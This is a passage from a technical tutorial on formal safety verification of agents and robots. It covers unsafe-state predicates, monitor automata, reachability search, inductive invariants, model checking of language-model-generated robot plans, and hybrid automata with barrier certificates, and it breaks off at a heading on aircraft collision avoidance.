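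The joint state at the moment of contact can therefore be the same whether the robot or the cyclist was at fault. RSS also bases fault on earlier events. If a car enters a running pedestrian's path far enough ahead and the pedestrian fails to stop, the pedestrian is responsible. For someone running at 10 km/h, the 2017 paper gives this distance as roughly 15 m, although its stated parameters give about 5 m. Fault can be expressed as a condition on the present state only if that state records whether there was enough room when the car entered the path.

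### Harm that is already unavoidable

A robot that moves at 3 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s² needs 2.25 m to stop. If a person is standing 1 m in front of it and neither can move aside, a collision is already certain. The state must include the robot's speed, because a slower robot in the same place could still stop in time.

Whether the unsafe set U should include states in which harm is already unavoidable depends on how many steps the check covers. If the check has no time limit, U needs to contain only collisions, since the check will cover the later states where they happen. If it covers a fixed number of steps, the collision may come after the last one. The bounded safety property used by Akintunde and colleagues requires every state within the first k steps to be safe, so a system can satisfy it and still crash at step k + 1. If U included the states in which harm is unavoidable, the check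 would detect a crash that was certain by step k.

*Safety Guarantees for Hybrid Systems* (Jungers and Athanasopoulos, 2020) describes how to find these states. The method starts with all states outside the unsafe set and repeatedly removes those from which no available action keeps the system among the remaining ones (a later section on environments that act as opponents explains the calculation). A braking distance is often an easier substitute for this calculation. The dangerous set in RSS is even more conservative, since it includes states in which a collision is unavoidable only if the front car brakes hard.

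### Harm from doing nothing

The chemical reactor in the previous section overheated because its computer left the valves as they were. A specification that only listed forbidden actions, such as opening the wrong valve, would not have ruled this out. Chen and Motet (2009), in *Formalizing Safety Requirements Using Controlling Automata*, classify the overheating as a system accident, in which each component meets its requirements but their interaction causes harm.

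The predicate should describe the harmful condition, such as a temperature above the limit, so that it covers harm the agent causes by acting or by failing to act. The model must also let the environment change while the agent does nothing. Otherwise the temperature would never rise while the agent waited, and the check would miss the fault.

A requirement to act can also need a timer. Chen and Motet give the requirement "opening catalyst must be followed by opening water", which sets no deadline. The state can include a timer that starts when the catalyst enters and stops when the water valve opens. The predicate can then forbid any state in which the timer exceeds, say, 30 seconds.

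Under RSS's rule about avoidable accidents, the agent must take evasive action if another car fails to respond properly and a permitted manoeuvre would avoid the accident. To check whether a manoeuvre would do so, RSS assumes that the other car keeps its present acceleration, or stops if it is already braking. To express a failure to take evasive action as an unsafe state, the state must include the agent's latest action, so that the predicate can compare it with the actions the agent could have taken.

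### Mistaken beliefs

Suppose the robot's camera misses a pedestrian in the road, and the robot drives onto the crossing believing it is clear. The joint state is still (cross, crossing), so it is unsafe and the predicate doesn't need to change. But the state must include the robot's belief, like any other memory that affects its actions, and the model must allow that belief to be wrong.

Chen and Motet describe an example from the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket. Its inertial reference system failed and sent an error signal, which the control system treated as orientation data. The control system then swung the nozzle as far as it would go. A model that assumes the reported orientation is always correct contains no run in which this happens.

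One can also forbid the mistaken belief itself, with a predicate such as "the robot believes that the road is clear while somebody is in it". This condition is relational because it compares the agent's state with the environment's. It is stricter than forbidding collisions, since it also rules out states in which the robot is mistaken but far enough from the crossing to correct its mistake in time. A later section discusses further problems with checking an agent's beliefs and choices.

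The controller can use only its measurements, so it needs a wider margin if they may be wrong. In the following-distance example, if the sensor can overstate the gap by up to 2 m, the measured gap must be at least 58.5 m. If it can also overstate the front car's speed by 1 m/s, the margin must grow by another 2.4 m. Such a margin works only if the errors have a known limit. Koopman and colleagues point out that a series of very inaccurate readings always has some probability, however small.

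RSS makes a similar assumption about road users the car can't see. The car must allow for one in any hidden place, but only one moving at a reasonable speed. Without this assumption, a car whose view is blocked by a building could never join a main road, because another car might always be coming fast enough to hit it.

### A one-bit record of a past event

Some harm can't be detected from the present state alone. Suppose a software agent emails a confidential file to a stranger and then deletes the message from its "sent" folder. If the model's environment consists only of the agent's own files and folders, the environment's state is the same as it was before the email, even though the agent can't take the file back.

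As with the robot's horn in the first section, the solution is to add a variable to the joint state, here a single bit h. It starts at 0 and changes according to this rule:

h′ = 1 if h = 1 or the forbidden act occurs in this step; otherwise h′ = 0

The states are now triples (a, e, h) in A × E × {0, 1}, so there are at most twice as many as before. The unsafe set contains every triple with h = 1, so "an irreversible act has occurred" is a condition on the present state. The bit h never returns to 0, so anyone can tell from the last state of a finite run whether such an act occurred. The agent must have no action that resets the bit, or it could erase the record of the act.

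Akintunde and colleagues use an extra component with the value 0 or 1 for a different purpose. Their method needs every step to have the same number of possible next states, so they add dummy states where there are too few and set the component to 1 in the real ones. Each condition in the specification then also requires this component to be greater than 0.9.

A bit can also indicate who was at fault when the cyclist hit the stopped robot. It becomes 1 if the robot stops without leaving enough room, and returns to 0 when the robot drives off. The unsafe set then includes states where the two are in contact and the robot is either moving or stopped with the bit at 1.

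RSS needs such a bit. Two cars are in a dangerous situation when they are too close both along the road and sideways, and the proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. If the cars were side by side and drifted together, they must correct their sideways movement. If one was behind the other and came too close, it must brake. The cars' current positions and speeds don't always show which of these happened, but one bit can record it. Rules about longer sequences of events may need more memory, and the next section shows how to add it.

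## Checking safety as reachability in finite automata

A single bit can record that an event has occurred, but some rules depend on the order of events. "Never send after access is revoked" permits a message before the revocation and forbids it afterwards. To check such a rule, the modeller adds a monitor, a small automaton that reads the run and enters a bad state if the rule is broken. The system obeys the rule if no run takes the monitor into its bad state, so checking the rule becomes a reachability problem. *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2010) works out this reduction for finite systems and analyses its computational complexity.

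### Bad prefixes and monitors

If each joint state is labelled with the facts that hold in it, a run produces an infinite sequence of labels. A property is the set L of such sequences that the rule permits. A finite sequence x is a bad prefix for L if every infinite continuation of x lies outside L. L is a safety language if every infinite sequence outside L starts with a bad prefix.

For example, let L contain only two sequences, one all zeros and the other all ones. Any other sequence of zeros and ones contains 01 or 10, and once either has appeared, no continuation can produce a sequence in L. So L is a safety language.

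Suppose an agent can send messages and an administrator can revoke its access. The relevant facts are "send" and "revoke". The sequence {send}, {revoke}, {}, {send} is a bad prefix for the access rule, since nothing later can undo the last message. The first three labels are not a bad prefix, because the agent might never send again.

A monitor for this rule needs three states. It starts in "open", and the table gives its next state for each label:

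| Monitor state | Neither | Send only | Revoke only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open | open | open | revoked | revoked |
| revoked | revoked | bad | revoked | bad |
| bad | bad | bad | bad | bad |

To fill in the table, the modeller has to settle questions that the English sentence leaves open. If a message and the first revocation fall in the same step, this monitor treats the message as permitted, because the agent did not send it *after* the revocation. The table also has no transition from "revoked" to "open", so if the administrator can restore access, the modeller has to add one, along with a label for restoring access.

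### The product of system and monitor

The next step combines the system and the monitor into a product, whose states are pairs (w, q) of a joint state w and a monitor state q. The successors of (w, q) are the pairs (w′, q′) where w′ is a permitted successor of w and q′ is a state the monitor can enter from q when it reads the label of w. The monitor only reads labels, so it doesn't change what the agent or the environment can do.

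Take an agent that alternates between writing a message and sending it. If it sees a revocation while it is writing, it waits for one step and then carries on. The administrator is either silent or revoking, and is always silent in the step after a revocation. The agent and the administrator move simultaneously. This gives 2 × 2 joint states and 12 product states, and the following run reaches a bad one:

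| Step | Agent | Administrator | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | writing | silent | open |
| 1 | sending | revoking | open |
| 2 | writing | silent | revoked |
| 3 | sending | silent | revoked |
| 4 | writing | silent | bad |

The joint states at steps 0 and 2 are the same, and only the monitor distinguishes them. (The monitor enters its bad state at step 4 because it reads each label one step late.)

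The agent fails because it does not keep a record of the revocation. We can fix this by adding a third state, "stopped", which the agent enters whenever it observes a revocation and never leaves. The product now has 18 states. The system can reach only six of these, none of which is bad. The agent may still send a message in the same step that the administrator revokes access. If a stricter rule forbade this, an agent that cannot foresee revocations could comply only by never sending messages.

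The reduction works for any safety language, provided that the monitor is in a bad state exactly when the input read so far is a bad prefix. If the product reaches a bad state, the run so far is a bad prefix, so any continuation violates the property. Conversely, a run that violates the property starts with a bad prefix, which takes the monitor into a bad state.

The same monitor can also run beside the real system and stop it before a violation. Basin and colleagues (2012) summarise Fred Schneider's result that a mechanism able only to watch a sequence of actions and halt it can enforce safety properties and no others. More powerful mechanisms can also insert or suppress actions. Unlike monitoring, checking the product covers every run of the model before anyone switches the system on.

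### Tight and fine automata

People often write rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as G ("always"), F ("eventually") and X ("in the next step") to ordinary logic. The access rule becomes

G(revoke → X G ¬send)

This means that the agent never sends after a step in which a revocation occurs. Software can translate such a formula into an automaton. The usual translation produces an automaton for infinite sequences, so a checker has to look for a cycle that the system could repeat forever. For a safety property, the checker only needs to look for a bad prefix, which is simpler and gives the user a finite error trace.

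Kupferman and Vardi call an automaton tight if it accepts exactly the bad prefixes of a property. The three-state monitor is tight for the access rule, but in general a tight automaton can be very large, because a violation may be certain before it is visible.

An adaptation of one of their examples shows why. A courier robot serves n addresses, and after its first restart it must go directly to an address it has never visited. If the robot has visited every address and then restarts, a violation is already certain, although the robot has not yet gone anywhere wrong. To accept this prefix, the automaton has to keep track of which addresses the robot has visited. There are 2ⁿ possible sets of visited addresses, so the automaton needs at least 2ⁿ states, which is 1,048,576 for 20 addresses.

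We can save most of these states by waiting one more step, until the robot actually goes to an old address or restarts again. A nondeterministic automaton, which accepts if any of its branches does, can use a separate branch for each address. The branch for address 7 records only whether the robot has visited address 7, then restarted, then gone to 7 again. For 20 addresses, 43 states are enough. Such an automaton is called fine because it accepts at least one bad prefix of every run that violates the property, though perhaps not the shortest one, so it detects some violations a little late.

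For temporal logic, the number of states a tight automaton can need is one exponential higher. If each address is a binary number with k digits, there are 2ᵏ addresses and 2 to the power 2ᵏ sets of addresses. With five digits that is 2³², about 4.3 billion sets, although the length of the formula grows only with k². Kupferman and Vardi prove that a tight automaton for a formula of length n can need a number of states doubly exponential in √n, but never more than doubly exponential in n.

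A fine automaton usually avoids this. For most formulas, one can obtain it from the ordinary automaton for violations by changing which states are accepting, and its size is at most exponential in the length of the formula. The exceptions are formulas with a particular kind of redundancy. In a mild case, "always p, unless q is both true and false in the next step", the formula simply requires p always, but the fine automaton detects a violation one step late. In formulas that Kupferman and Vardi call pathologically safe, worse redundancy may cause the automaton to miss a violation altogether. They therefore suggest searching first. If the search finds a violation, the system is wrong. If it finds none, a further test determines whether the formula is pathologically safe, and if so, the user should simplify it.

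Early versions of their paper left open whether pathological formulas also have small fine automata. Kupferman and Lampert, in *On the Construction of Fine Automata for Safety Properties*, proved that every safety formula in linear temporal logic, including the pathological ones, has a fine automaton of at most exponential size. They report that formulas on which the earlier constructions fail occur in practice, so the result has some practical use.

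### Forward and backward search

Once the rule is a set of unsafe states, we check whether the system can reach one. Forward search begins with the starting states and repeatedly adds the successors of every state found so far. It stops when it finds an unsafe state or when a round adds nothing new. In a finite system, one of these must eventually happen.

The slow robot from the section on composition can stay on the crossing for any number of steps. Forward search gives these layers:

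| Step | New joint states |
|---|---|
| 0 | (far, away) |
| 1 | (near, away), (near, waiting) |
| 2 | (cross, away), (cross, waiting), (near, crossing) |
| 3 | (far, waiting), (far, crossing), (cross, crossing) |

The layers contain 1, 2, 3 and 3 new states, and the unsafe state appears at step 3. If the search records where each state came from, it can trace the path back and return a counterexample:

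(far, away) → (near, away) → (cross, waiting) → (cross, crossing)

The robot enters an empty crossing as the pedestrian arrives at the kerb, then fails to leave before the pedestrian steps out. Because the search goes layer by layer, no counterexample is shorter. The designer can also see from this counterexample what to fix, since every step before the last would have been harmless if the robot had left promptly.

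Backward search starts with the unsafe states and repeatedly adds their predecessors. For the slow robot, the only predecessor of (cross, crossing) is (cross, waiting). The next round adds (near, away) and (cross, away), and the third includes the starting state, so the system is unsafe. For the original robot, which always leaves the crossing after one step, the unsafe state has no predecessor, so backward search ends immediately and the system is safe. Forward search has to visit all eight reachable states to show this.

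Neither direction is always better. Backward search can spend time on unreachable states that lead to harm, while forward search can spend it on reachable states that are far from harm.

### State explosion

Both searches become difficult when a model has many parts, because the number of joint states is the product of the parts' state counts. One robot and ten pedestrians, each with three states, have 3¹¹ = 177,147 joint states. With twenty pedestrians, there are about 10.5 billion. Monitors also multiply the number, so adding five three-state monitors to the model with ten pedestrians gives about 43 million.

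Sometimes most of these states differ only in ways that don't affect safety. If the pedestrians all follow the same rule and the robot enters only when everyone is away, it doesn't matter which pedestrian is waiting, so the model can track just how many are away, waiting and crossing. Ten pedestrians can be divided among three states in 66 ways, so the model shrinks from 177,147 joint states to 3 × 66 = 198 without losing anything relevant to safety.

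Symbolic search keeps all the states but describes sets of them with formulas instead of listing them. With ten pedestrians, the single formula "the robot is not on the crossing, or nobody is crossing" describes 119,122 joint states. The search computes the successors of a whole set in one operation. Schuppan (2006), in *Liveness Checking as Safety Checking to Find Shortest Counterexamples to Linear Time Properties*, explains the most common representation, the binary decision diagram. This is a graph that branches on one variable at a time and stores repeated parts only once. A poor variable order can make the diagram exponentially larger than a good one would, and some sets have no small diagram in any order.

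Bounded model checking instead asks for a run of a fixed length k that ends in an unsafe state. The question is a single logical formula,

Start(s₀) ∧ R(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ R(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ Unsafe(sₖ)

A SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true, then searches for suitable states s₀, …, sₖ. For the slow robot, it finds none when k = 0, 1 or 2, and it finds the counterexample above when k = 3.

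If the solver finds no path to an unsafe state up to some k, the result covers all runs only if every reachable state is reachable within k steps. The original robot can reach all eight of its states within three steps, so checking k = 0 to 3 would be enough, but someone has to establish that bound separately. According to Schuppan, industry adopted bounded model checking very quickly even though at first it could find errors but not prove their absence.

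Abstraction merges many states into one. Suppose we merge "waiting" and "crossing" into "present" in the original crossing. The merged model must treat (cross, present) as unsafe, because that state includes the original unsafe state, and it can reach (cross, present) in two steps. The real system cannot follow this run to a collision, because a pedestrian who was away one step earlier can at most be waiting. The counterexample is therefore spurious, and we have to split "present" again. Many tools automate this cycle by starting with a coarse model, testing each counterexample against the detailed one, and splitting states where the counterexample is spurious. If the coarse model is safe, the detailed one is too, since merging states in this way only adds runs.

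### Proof by inductive invariant

One can prove safety without computing the reachable set by finding an inductive invariant, which is a set of joint states that contains all the starting states and that no transition leaves. Every run stays inside such a set, so if the set contains no unsafe state, the system is safe.

In the original simultaneous crossing, "not (cross, crossing)" is itself an inductive invariant. The starting state satisfies it. A step could violate it only if the robot entered the crossing just as the pedestrian started to cross. The robot can enter only if the pedestrian is away, and the pedestrian can start to cross only if they are waiting. The pedestrian can't be both away and waiting, so no step can violate the invariant.

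The same proof works for any number of pedestrians, without getting longer, because the robot enters only when everyone is away and nobody can go from away to crossing in one step.

Often the safety condition is true but not inductive, and one has to strengthen it. For the agent that stops when it sees a revocation, "the monitor is not in its bad state" is always true but not inductive, since a step from (sending, silent, revoked) leads to a bad state. No run reaches (sending, silent, revoked), but the condition doesn't exclude it. If we add "if the monitor is in revoked, the agent is stopped", the condition becomes inductive. The monitor moves from open to revoked only when it reads a revocation, and in the same step the agent sees the revocation and stops. After that, the agent never sends.

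The algorithm IC3 finds such strengthenings automatically. *CIll* (2026), which uses language models to propose invariants, describes how IC3 works. IC3 maintains a series of sets F₀, F₁, …, Fₖ, where Fᵢ contains every state reachable within i steps and possibly others. When it finds a bad state in the last set, it checks whether any state in the previous set leads to it. If one does, IC3 examines that state in the same way. When it excludes a state, it also tries to exclude similar ones. It then checks which exclusions also hold for later sets, and it stops when two neighbouring sets are equal, because that set is an inductive invariant.

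For the stopping agent, working backwards like this from the bad state leads first to (sending, silent, revoked) and then to (writing, silent, revoked). No state leads to (writing, silent, revoked), so the algorithm can exclude it, and then exclude (sending, silent, revoked) too. If it generalises both exclusions to ignore the administrator, they amount to the condition that we added by hand.

Invariants and counterexamples are often hard to find but easy to check, so one needn't trust the program that found them. *IC3-Evolve* (2026) relies on this in an experiment where a language model rewrites the heuristics of an IC3 solver. If the modified solver answers "unsafe", a separate program replays the trace to confirm that it reaches a bad state. If it answers "safe", another program validates the invariant. A solver that fails either check is rejected, however fast it is. *Circuit-Based Program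 Verification* (2026) reports that the main competitions for software and hardware verifiers also require and validate such evidence.

### Any number of agents

A designer may not know how many robots or pedestrians there will be. Parameterised verification asks whether a system is safe for every number of identical participants. *Parameterized Reachability for Register Machines with Data* (2026) notes the basic difficulty, which is that even if each participant has finitely many states, an unlimited number of them gives an infinite state space. (The next section discusses systems that are infinite for a different reason, because their variables are continuous.)

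No algorithm can solve the problem in general. *On Parameterized Verification Over Tree Topologies* (2026) notes that safety is undecidable even if the participants are arranged in a line and communicate only by taking a step together. Methods therefore apply to restricted classes of systems. *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025) notes that only certain classes have a cutoff, a number such that if the system is safe with that many participants, it is safe with any number. For those classes, an ordinary finite check is enough.

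Felli and colleagues, whose example is a swarm of robots attacking a position defended by a cannon, don't use a cutoff. They search backward using formulas such as "some robot is at the target", which don't specify the number of robots. Each round computes a formula for the states that can reach an already found state in one step. The search stops with "unsafe" if these include a possible starting state, and with "safe" if a round adds no new states. In the swarm example, the result also covers every combination of snow-covered paths, because the formulas don't specify which paths have snow.

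Under interleaved semantics, where robots may stay idle during a shared action, an answer of "safe" or "unsafe" is always correct. The search finds every unsafe system but might run forever on a safe one. Felli and colleagues prove that it terminates if the rules and the unsafe condition never compare the variables of two different agents. The unsafe condition can be "both robots are at the target", which compares each robot's position with a constant, but not "both robots are in the same place", which compares their positions with each other. Under concurrent semantics, where every robot that can take part must do so, only a "safe" answer is certain to be correct. The method can fail to track some of the robots, so it may report an attack that could not happen.

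### Plans written by a language model

In *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning*, Yang, Ward and colleagues (2024) apply the product construction to robot programs written by GPT-4o-mini. Their software parses each program into a tree and converts the tree into an automaton. The environment has one state for every combination of facts the robot can observe, and it can move from any state to any other in one step. A model checker then tests the product of the program automaton and the environment against rules in temporal logic.

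In one experiment, a wheeled robot had to turn right at an intersection and was not allowed to drive in the step after it observed a pedestrian. One of the generated programs checked for pedestrians, stopped if it saw one, and then drove on without checking again. The model checker found the run in which a second pedestrian arrives during the stop. Another program for the same task passed. In a second experiment, a robot had to fetch a backpack and was allowed to ask for help only if both a person and the backpack were in the room. The checker found a run that trials of the robot would probably miss, in which someone takes the backpack and answers "no", and the robot then asks the next person to hand over a backpack that is no longer there.

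Yang and colleagues also used the checker to produce training data. Fine-tuning the model on 100 programs that had passed took less than five minutes and raised the probability that a new driving program met the rules to nearly 100%. On other robots and tasks, the probability rose by 30% on average.

However, the checker tests only the formula it is given. One of the driving rules seems intended to prevent needless stops, but as printed it forbids the robot to stop when there is a stop sign but no pedestrian or car, probably because of a misplaced negation. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents in the physical world, warns that writing a correct specification is error-prone.

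Their theorem about combining plans also has a problem. It states that running one plan after another is safe if each plan satisfies a safety property and the step between them never completes a bad prefix. Long plans would then not need to be checked as a whole. But suppose an administrator revokes access during the first plan, and the second plan starts with an idle step and then sends a message. Each plan obeys the access rule on its own, and nothing happens at the junction, so the theorem's conditions hold. The combined plan still sends a message after access is revoked.

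The theorem does hold for rules like the one about pedestrians, where a violation always consists of two consecutive steps and so must lie within one plan or at the junction. For rules with a longer memory, the check has to pass the monitor's state from one plan to the next. The second plan would then start with the monitor in "revoked", and the checker would find the violation. This still avoids building the whole combined plan, as long as the checker tests each plan from every monitor state in which an earlier plan can end.

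These programs are short, and their environments have only a few observable facts. With 20 facts, the environment alone would have more than a million states. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for specifying and verifying agent behaviour, found no study that model-checked plans at the scale of realistic software tasks, which can involve hundreds of actions. Such tasks also need rules about amounts, names and other data, which a later section covers.

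### Liveness

A robot that never moves passes every check in this section so far. Ruling it out requires a liveness property, such as "the robot eventually crosses". Such a property has no bad prefixes, so no monitor of the kind described above can detect its violation.

For finite systems, Schuppan and his supervisor Armin Biere found a way to turn liveness into safety. If a finite system can avoid an event forever, it can do so by going through some states once and then repeating a loop. The translation adds a second copy of the state variables to the model, and at one arbitrary moment the model saves its current state there. An extra bit records whether the event has happened. If the system returns to the saved state, it has closed a loop, and if the bit is still 0, it could repeat that loop forever without the event. Whether a loop has closed without the event is now a condition on the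 current state, so an ordinary reachability check can test for it.

The original crossing robot fails this check in two steps. After the first step the joint state is (near, waiting), and the model saves it. The pedestrian keeps waiting, so the robot stays where it is, and the second step ends in the same state. The robot would never deliver its parcels if somebody stood at the kerb forever. We can reasonably assume that nobody does, and the translation can include this assumption by counting only loops in which the pedestrian is not always waiting. Under this assumption the robot always crosses eventually.

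Apart from a few extra bits, the translation squares the number of states. The 9 joint states of the crossing become 81, which is still manageable, but the 177,147 states with ten pedestrians become about 31 billion. This growth is less of a problem for symbolic search, because the number of variables only doubles. In Schuppan's experiments the overhead was acceptable, and the translated model was sometimes faster to check than the original with a conventional liveness algorithm.

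### Properties that compare several runs

Some requirements are about how runs compare with each other. Suppose an agent knows a confidential salary and also announces the time of a public meeting. If it announces three o'clock when the salary is high and four o'clock when it is low, anyone who knows this rule can tell from the announcement whether the salary is high or low. Each announcement is harmless by itself, so a monitor that reads only one run cannot detect the leak. The violation consists of two runs that differ only in the secret but produce different public messages.

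One can sometimes recover a reachability problem by modelling two copies of the system side by side. Both receive the same public inputs but different secrets, and a state is unsafe if their public outputs differ. This again roughly squares the number of states, and it works only if the secret and the inputs determine the outputs. If the agent may choose either meeting time for unrelated reasons, the copies' outputs can differ without any leak. One must then check whether every run with one secret has a matching run with the other, which can't be done by searching for an unsafe state in the two copies.

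## Continuous states and hybrid automata

The searches in the previous section require the joint state to have finitely many values. The crossing example had finitely many because its model recorded only whether the robot was far from the crossing, near it or on it. A physical robot's speed and distance from the crossing are real numbers. There are infinitely many distances between 2 m and 3 m alone, so no program can visit the states one by one.

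Time is continuous too, so a moving robot has no "next" position. A model could advance in fixed steps, but it might miss what happens between them. For example, if two aircraft approach each other at 300 m/s and the model advances one second at a time, they can pass through each other without the model ever reaching a collision state.

### A robot that brakes before the crossing

A hybrid automaton combines a finite set of modes with variables that change continuously. Doyen, Frehse and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of Hybrid Systems*, define it by these main parts:

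- Each mode has differential equations, which give the rate at which each variable changes. The rate of x is written ẋ.
- Each mode has a staying condition. The system must leave the mode before this condition becomes false.
- A jump leads from one mode to another, or back to the same one. It has a guard, which says when the system may take it, and a reset, which can give variables new values.
- A starting condition and an unsafe condition each pick out a region of values in each mode.

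Suppose a person is standing on the crossing and a delivery robot approaches at 3 m/s. The robot checks its distance to the crossing every 0.1 s and brakes at the first check at which this distance is at most 3 m. Let x be this distance in metres, v the robot's speed in m/s, and c a clock measuring seconds since the last check.

| Mode | Equations | Staying condition | Jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| driving | ẋ = −v, v̇ = 0, ċ = 1 | v = 3 and c ≤ 0.1 | If c = 0.1 and x > 3, reset c to 0 and keep driving. If c = 0.1 and x ≤ 3, go to braking. |
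| braking | ẋ = −v, v̇ = −2, ċ = 0 | v ≥ 0 | If v = 0, go to stopped. |
| stopped | ẋ = 0, v̇ = 0, ċ = 0 | always true | none |

The robot starts in the driving mode with x between 10 and 12, v = 3 and c = 0. The unsafe set is the region x ≤ 0, in any mode. If the agent is the robot's software, its state consists of the mode and the clock, while the distance, the speed and the person belong to the environment.

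A state of the automaton is a mode together with a value for each variable. A transition is either a jump, which takes no time, or a continuous transition, which can last for any duration during which the variables follow the equations and the staying condition remains true. The automaton is therefore a transition system with infinitely many states, and the criterion for safety is the same as before. Because a continuous transition can end at any moment, every state the system passes through is reachable, so the criterion covers even brief collisions.

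This automaton is simple enough to solve by hand. The robot travels 0.3 m between checks, so it starts to brake between 2.7 and 3 m from the crossing. It needs 2.25 m to stop, so it comes to rest between 0.45 and 0.75 m before the crossing and is safe.

### Which systems an algorithm can decide

A problem is decidable if some algorithm always answers it correctly in finite time. For hybrid automata, safety is decidable only in restricted classes. The best known class is timed automata, where every variable is a clock that runs at rate 1, and jumps may only compare clocks with constants and reset them. An algorithm can then merge the infinitely many clock values into finitely many groups. If an automaton has one clock and compares it only with whole numbers up to 3, the values 1.2 and 1.7 give the same result in every comparison. The algorithm needs only eight groups: the values 0, 1, 2 and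 3, the three gaps between them, and everything above 3. With several clocks, it must also group values by which clock will reach its next whole number first.

In a rectangular automaton, each rate lies between constant bounds, as in a tank that fills at 1 to 2 litres per second. The automaton is initialised if every jump that changes the bounds on a variable's rate also resets that variable to a value that doesn't depend on the old one. Safety is decidable for initialised rectangular automata, because an algorithm can translate them into timed automata. A third decidable class, o-minimal automata, allows richer equations but requires jumps to reset all the continuous variables.

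Safety is undecidable for rectangular automata without the reset requirement. Doyen and colleagues report that a single variable with two different rates is enough to make it undecidable, even if all the others are clocks. A stopwatch is such a variable, since it runs at rate 1 or pauses at rate 0. A model might use one to record the total time a robot has spent on crossings. A variable that keeps its exact value when its rate changes can store an arbitrarily large number in its decimal places, which lets the automaton simulate any computer program. An algorithm that decided safety for these automata could therefore decide whether any given program halts, which Turing proved impossible.

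Whether a rectangular automaton can reach an unsafe state is undecidable in general, even within a given time limit. The time-limited problem is decidable if no variable can both rise and fall.

The braking robot belongs to none of these classes, because the rate of x depends on v and most jumps leave x unchanged. Undecidability means that no single algorithm can decide every system in a class, but individual systems may still be easy to check, as this one was.

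A weaker form of forward search still works. It alternately adds the states that the system can reach by letting time pass and those it can reach by jumping. If each step is exact, the search eventually finds any violation, but it may run forever on a safe system. Exact steps are possible when the bounds on the rates are constant, because the sets are then polyhedra, shapes with flat faces. These steps can take a lot of computation, because some operations need a list of a polyhedron's faces and others a list of its corners, and one list can be much longer than the other. For example, a cube in 20 dimensions has 40 faces and 1,048,576 corners.

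### Over-approximation

For most other equations, tools can't compute the reachable set exactly, so they compute an over-approximation R̂, a set that contains every reachable state and possibly some unreachable ones. If R̂ ∩ Unsafe = ∅, no reachable state is unsafe, so the system is safe. If R̂ overlaps the unsafe set, the system may still be safe, because the overlap may consist entirely of unreachable states. *Power System CBFs* (2026), which applies this test to electricity grids, calls it "sound and one-sided".

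If we couldn't solve the equations for the robot's braking, which begins with x between 2.7 and 3, we could divide the 1.5 s of braking into short steps. The robot slows down during each step, so the distance it covers is at most its speed at the start of the step times the step's length, and at least its speed at the end times that length. With steps of 0.5 s, the speeds at the start and end of the steps are 3, 2, 1 and 0 m/s. The robot therefore covers at most 0.5 × (3 + 2 + 1) = 3 m and at least 0.5 × (2 + 1 + 0) = 1.5 m.

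| Length of step | Smallest final distance | Largest final distance | Overlap with x ≤ 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | −0.3 m | 1.5 m | yes |
| 0.25 s | 0.075 m | 1.125 m | no |
| 0.1 s | 0.3 m | 0.9 m | no |
| exact solution | 0.45 m | 0.75 m | no |

The overlap in the first row is a false alarm, and halving the step is enough to prove safety. But if the robot started braking at 2.5 m instead of 3 m, some runs would end as much as 5 cm inside the crossing, and the check would report an overlap however short the steps were. The user can't tell from an overlap alone whether it is a false alarm. To find out, the user can refine the calculation or look for an actual run that ends in a collision.

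The error also grows with the horizon. In the braking example, each step of length h adds an error of h² metres at each end of the interval, so with steps of 0.1 s the error at each end grows by 10 cm per second of braking. It can grow much faster, because each step starts from a set that earlier errors have enlarged. If the system's motion doubles the distance between neighbouring states in each step, an error of 1 mm becomes about 1 m after ten steps.

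Some systems pull neighbouring states together, which helps keep the computed bounds narrow, but their width still depends on the method. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2025) compared tools on a model of enzyme activity whose seven variables settle towards an equilibrium. In the hardest version, each variable starts in an interval 0.2 wide. After 20 units of time, the interval for the fourth variable was 0.031 wide when computed with the tool JuliaReach and 2.07 wide with DynIbex. Both intervals contain all the reachable values, so the true width is at most 0.031 and nearly all of DynIbex's interval is error.

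A result can sometimes be extended beyond the time horizon of the calculation. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Althoff, Forets and colleagues, 2025) describes how the toolbox CORA did this for a platoon of three vehicles. CORA enlarged the reachable set at 50 s by 1% and checked that the system later returned to this enlarged set. From there the same behaviour can only repeat, so the result holds for all time.

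### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate proves safety for unlimited time without computing the reachable set. It is the continuous counterpart of an inductive invariant. Write z for the values of all the variables and f_m(z) for their rates in mode m. The certificate consists of a function B_m for each mode, which must meet four conditions:

1. B_m(z) ≤ 0 in every starting state.
2. B_m(z) > 0 in every unsafe state.
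3. ∇B_m(z) · f_m(z) ≤ 0 wherever the staying condition of m holds.
4. If B_m(z) ≤ 0 and a jump leads from (m, z) to (n, z′), then B_n(z′) ≤ 0.

The expression in the third condition is the rate at which B_m changes as the variables follow the equations. B therefore starts at or below zero, never rises between jumps, and can't become positive in a jump. Since B is positive in every unsafe state, no run reaches one.

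For the braking robot, these functions work:

- In driving, B = 3 − 3c − x.
- In braking and stopped, B = v²/4 + 0.4 − x.

The second function is the robot's braking distance plus a margin of 0.4 m, minus the distance it has left. While the robot brakes, v²/4 changes at the rate (v/2) × (−2) = −v and −x changes at the rate v, so B stays constant. B also stays constant while the robot drives, and it is at most −7 at the start. When the robot begins to brake, c is 0.1, so the first function guarantees that x is at least 2.7. The second function is then at most 2.25 + 0.4 − 2.7 = −0.05. B therefore stays negative throughout, and since both functions are positive at x ≤ 0, the robot never reaches the crossing.

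A good invariant can save a great deal of computation. Geretti and colleagues include a chemical reaction in which the concentrations of three substances always add up to the same total. KeYmaera X proved this in half a second, for all values of the reaction's constants at once, because the three rates add up to zero. The four tools that compute sets step by step took between 69 seconds and 105 minutes for each choice of constants, and could only confine the total to a narrow interval. (They also bounded the individual concentrations, which the proof did not.)

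Finding B is the hard part. A common approach is to choose a polynomial with unknown coefficients and have a solver search for suitable values. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that candidate functions often come from data, or apply only locally or to particular kinds of hybrid system. A function that comes from data is still a valid certificate if someone proves that it satisfies the four conditions.

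### Collision avoidance between aircraft

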